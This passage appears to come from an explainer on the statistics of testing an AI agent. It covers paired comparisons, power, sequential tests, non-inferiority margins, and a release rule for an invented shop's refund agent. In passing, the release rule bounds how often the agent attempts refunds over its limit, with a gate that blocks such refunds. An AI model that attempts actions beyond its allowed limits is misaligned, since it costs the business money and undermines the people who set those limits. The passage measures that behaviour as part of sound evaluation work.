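Wang's second example uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. One run scored higher throughout training. The difference could easily have been chance in an unpaired analysis, but a paired analysis put it 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Such closely related models tend to succeed on the same tasks, so pairing helps more than it would with unrelated models.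 The shop's two versions use the same model and differ only in the prompt, so pairing should help in much the same way.

Wang found across many tests that, in paired comparisons, the noise between runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. When a team has only one answer per question and no time for a full analysis, Wang suggests using the ordinary standard error of one model's score as a rough standard error for the difference between two models' scores. All the data came from tests that scored answers for correctness, and the analysis did not account for clusters such as tasks that share a template.

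### How many runs a 4-point gain needs

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the new version really is 4 points better, the shop's test had only a 28% chance of producing a significant result. The team should have calculated the test's power before the first run.

For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error has to be the true difference divided by 2.8, here 1.43 points. The number of tasks needed is

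n = 2.8² × (D + (W₁ + W₂)/k) / difference²

With five runs per task, this gives 7.85 × 0.05/0.0016, or about 245 tasks. The table compares this design with others that have the same power. The costs use the shop's invented prices of $30 to write a task and $2 per run, and assume that 60 tasks already exist and every run is new.

| Design | Runs of both versions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 245 tasks, 5 runs each | 2,450 | $10,450 |
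| 131 tasks, 12 runs each | 3,144 | $8,418 |
| The same 60 tasks, 90 runs each | 10,800 | $21,600 |
| 660 different tasks per version, 5 runs each | 6,600 | $51,000 |

Twelve runs per task are cheaper here than five, although five was best for estimating a single success rate. Pairing has already removed most of the variation between tasks, so reruns can reduce a larger share of what remains. Even with unlimited runs of the same 60 tasks, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the smallest difference the team could detect with 80% power would be 3.6 points.

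Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes through SWE-bench Verified each agent needs for 80% power. At the typical spread in their experiments, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

These figures account only for the noise between runs, so they can be used only to judge whether one agent is better on those 500 tasks. If the true difference varied between tasks as much as it did in the shop, the choice of 500 tasks would add a standard error of 0.45 points. Detecting a 1-point difference on software issues in general requires a standard error of at most 0.36 points, so no number of passes over the same 500 tasks would be enough.

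With enough tasks and runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on every question. The team should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter to the shop, instead of testing until it finds a significant one.

### Why stopping at a good result misleads

If the team keeps adding runs to its 300 and checks after each batch whether the gain has become significant, its false-alarm rate will rise above 5%. That rate applies to a single check at a time fixed in advance. Each further check is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result, and a team that stops at the first one won't see whether the difference shrinks with more runs.

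If two versions are equally good and the team makes equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one significant result is:

| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Half of these false alarms would favour the new version. A team that stops testing early only when the new version looks better will stop on lucky results but keep testing after unlucky ones, so the gains it publishes will be too large on average.

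The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and check the results once, after they finish. A team that wants to check twice can plan both checks in advance and test each at 2.5% instead of 5%, which keeps the total false-positive risk at or below 5%. Because the shop's team has already seen the unresolved 4-point difference, it should start a new test of the planned size, without counting the old runs.

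### A test that allows a look after every run

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* lets a team check the results after every run without raising the false-alarm rate. The test tracks the ratio of the probabilities of the results so far under two hypotheses.

Suppose the team wants to know whether the agent still succeeds in 90% of its runs of one task or has dropped to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. After each run, the team updates the ratio of the results' probability at an 80% success rate to their probability at 90%. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. The team stops and reports a drop if the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18, and stops and passes the agent if it falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

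The team can check the ratio after every run without pushing the chance of a false alarm far above the intended 5%. If the true rate is 90%, so nothing is wrong, the ratio averages 1 after any number of runs. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 in this way has at most a 1 in 18 chance, or 5.6%, of ever reaching 18.

In this example, the test needs about 54 runs on average, whether or not the agent has got worse. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 100. If the true rate is about 85%, between the two hypotheses, the average rises to about 80 runs, and some tests need many more. The team therefore needs to set a maximum number of runs and decide what to call a test that reaches it without an answer.

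### AgentAssay's three verdicts

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing tool with three verdicts. The tool gives a "pass" if the whole 95% interval for the success rate is at or above a threshold, a "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a threshold of 85% and an observed success rate of 90%, the verdict is inconclusive after 100 runs and a pass after 200. The shop can use the same three verdicts to avoid forcing a yes or no from too little data.

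Bhardwaj tested the tool in 7,605 runs with five models on shopping, customer-support and programming tasks, at a total cost of $227. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs, while the fixed design used 100.

But every run in that comparison succeeded, so there was no drop to detect. With the settings in the example above, 20 successes in a row are enough for a pass. The 78% therefore measures how quickly the test accepts an agent that never fails. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the test would save about half the runs. Bhardwaj's worked example gives an average of only 34 runs for an agent that has dropped to 80%, but the formula in the paper gives about 54.

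The runs were also very short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so they are weak evidence about agents that hold long conversations.

A second part of the tool compares "fingerprints", lists of 14 numbers that describe features of a run such as the mix of tools and the number of steps. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected behavioural changes 86% of the time (79% elsewhere in the paper), whereas comparing success rates detected none. Tests with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation, so the 86% doesn't measure how many harmful changes the method would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag.

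The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing recorded runs instead of starting new ones. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this method can't show whether a new version has got worse, because no recordings of it exist yet.

### What the guarantees assume

AgentAssay's error rates hold if the runs are independent and all have the same probability of success. Repeated runs of one task meet this condition reasonably well, unless the provider reuses stored answers or updates the model partway through, two dangers Bhardwaj names. The shop's 300 runs don't meet the condition as a group, because five runs of a hard task tend to fail together. If the team fed them all into one sequential test, the test would stop too early and have a higher error rate than planned.

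One of AgentAssay's guarantees is also wrong as stated. AgentAssay calls a new version worse only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least a chosen size. If that size is 10 points, the recommended number of runs gives at least a 90% chance of catching a true 10-point drop, according to Bhardwaj. But when the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop is smaller than that about half the time, so the verdict would be "fail" in about 50% of tests, "inconclusive" in 40% and "pass" in 10%.

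The pass rule is too generous in another way. A new version passes if its drop is not significant and the test had enough power. With the recommended number of runs, an observed drop of 5 points would pass, even though its 95% interval would include a drop of almost 12 points.

### Showing that a version is not much worse

A team that wants to rule out a harmful drop should test for one directly with a *non-inferiority test*. The team chooses the largest loss it would accept, called the *margin*, and passes the new version only if the interval for the difference excludes losses of that size or larger.

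Suppose the shop's team decided before the test to accept a loss of up to 3 points because the shorter prompt makes each conversation cheaper. The interval runs from −1.7 to +9.7 points. The new version passes because −1.7 is above −3, but the team still can't claim that it is better.

The team was lucky to get this result. If the two versions had been equally good, the test would have had only an 18% chance of passing the new one. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 436 tasks with five runs each, because a 3-point margin takes more data to resolve than a 4-point gain.

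The team must base the margin on how large a drop in success rate the shop can accept. If the team chose the margin after seeing the interval, it could always pick one that the new version meets. Small losses can also add up over several releases, since five releases that each lose 2 points leave the agent 10 points worse. The team can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum success rate or by comparing every new version with the same earlier version.

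### Many tasks, many prompts

Testing each of the 60 tasks separately for a drop would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 95%.

AgentAssay uses the *Holm–Bonferroni correction* to limit false positives when a team runs several tests. A test's *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. With m tests, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is larger than its threshold. Only the p-values before that one count as significant. With p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is larger than 0.05/2 = 0.025.

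The correction also shows when a test has too few runs to be worth doing. The most extreme possible result for one of the shop's tasks is five successes with the current version and none with the new one, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.004. With 60 tests, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0008 for any result to be significant, so no single task could count as significantly worse. The team can still read a task's trajectories, but it shouldn't make the task a condition for release.

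A similar problem arises when the team tries several prompts and keeps the best. If it tested five prompts exactly as good as the current one, the winner would still look about 2.4 points better on average. The team should retest the winner on new tasks and report only that result.

Requiring a version to meet several conditions before release makes a good version more likely to be held up. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each of four independent conditions, it meets all four only 66% of the time. The team should plan for this by giving each test more power or by setting fewer conditions. The tests need no correction for false passes, because adding conditions doesn't make it easier for a bad version to get through.

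### A release rule in six steps

The invented shop's team writes its rule down before the first run of the new version:

1. **Isolation checks.** All 14 results must be correct before each batch of runs.
2. **Grader checks.** The graders must give the right verdict on every known result.
3. **Boundary tests.** The refund gate must pass all 40 scripted checks.
4. **Sampled success rate.** The 95% interval must lie at or above 75%, and the new version must be no more than 3 points worse than the current one on the same tasks.
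5. **Bound on severe attempts.** The 95% upper bound on attempts at over-limit refunds must be at most 5% of conversations.
6. **Live comparison.** With real customers, the new version must be no more than 5 points worse than the current one.

This order keeps the team from harming anyone or spending money on results it can't use. A run could affect outsiders if the network is open, and an incorrect grader makes the success rate wrong. The boundary tests take seconds, and a fault in the gate would block the release whatever the agent's success rate.

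A failure in any of the first three steps blocks the release, even if the new version has a high average. If the new version succeeded in 99% of runs but the gate accepted expired approvals, the shop would fix the gate and repeat the checks before releasing anything.

The last three steps are statistical, so each can end in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. For example, the success rate fails only if its whole interval is below 75%. The 5% bound on over-limit attempts is loose because the gate stops such refunds, so an attempt does little more than annoy a customer. For a severe harm that no gate can stop, such as dangerous advice about a damaged battery, the bound would have to be far lower and the test far larger.

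The live comparison comes last because it involves real customers. The shop assigns each customer to one of the two versions at random, and an employee approves every refund before the shop pays it. The 12-point gap between simulated customers and human testers applies only to the current version, so the shop can't use it in place of the live comparison.

### The finished report

Suppose that in the live comparison the current version succeeds with 68 of 100 customers and the new one with 74 of 100. Each customer talks to only one version, so the comparison is unpaired, and the standard error of the difference in success rates is 6.4 points. The team planned to check the live results twice, so it uses a 97.5% interval each time.

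| Step | Environment | Result | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation checks | Test network | 14 of 14 correct | All correct | Pass |
| Grader checks | No model run | 360 of 360 correct, six per task | All correct | Pass |
| Boundary tests | No model run | 40 of 40 correct | All correct | Pass |
| Success rate | Simulated | 84% (78% to 90%) | Whole interval at or above 75% | Pass |
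| Difference from current version | Simulated, same 60 tasks | +4.0 points (−1.7 to +9.7) | Whole interval above −3 | Pass, improvement not shown |
| Tasks with an over-limit attempt | Simulated | 0 of 60 (upper bound 4.9%) | Upper bound at most 5% | Pass |
| Difference from current version | Live | +6 points (−8.4 to +20.4) | Whole interval above −5 | Inconclusive |

The table lists the verdicts without pooling any counts. Simulated and live runs have separate tables of detailed results. The report also gives the success rates for routine and approval tasks and how often all three runs succeeded. The team decided beforehand that these rates would guide its work on the agent but not the release decision.

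The severe-attempt result passed narrowly. If one of the 60 tasks had contained a severe attempt, the upper bound would have risen to 7.7% and the verdict would have been inconclusive.

The live result is also inconclusive, even though the new version did 6 points better. With 100 customers per version, the interval includes a loss of more than 5 points. AgentAssay's release procedure refers inconclusive results to a person. That is reasonable if the person can only order more testing or limit the release, but someone under pressure to ship could use the referral to ignore the rule.

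The shop therefore decides in advance that, if the first look is inconclusive, the new version will stay in the pilot, with an employee approving each refund, until each version has served 1,600 customers. If the two versions are equally good, the new one then has about an 80% chance of passing at the second and last look. If the result is still inconclusive, the current version stays in use.

### Current official guidance

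Official guidance covers parts of this rule, but much of it concerns models that answer questions rather than agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and agents, and its practices are voluntary. The draft has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to the draft in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

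NIST AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The shop could use this approach once it has results from several versions on the same tasks.

*Best Practice* (2026) was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on the NIST draft and advises outside evaluators to check statistical power when choosing a benchmark, balance the number of tasks and runs against the budget, and validate automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

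According to the guide, a comparison should always use the same graders and scoring criteria, but prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. For the shop, the prompt is part of the version under test, so it has to differ, while the tasks, simulated customer, graders and computing resources stay the same.

The guide does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft, METR's example protocol and the papers by Rabanser, Zhu and their colleagues. It therefore sets no margin, minimum success rate or bound on severe failures, and a team like the shop's has to base these on how much a failure would harm its customers.
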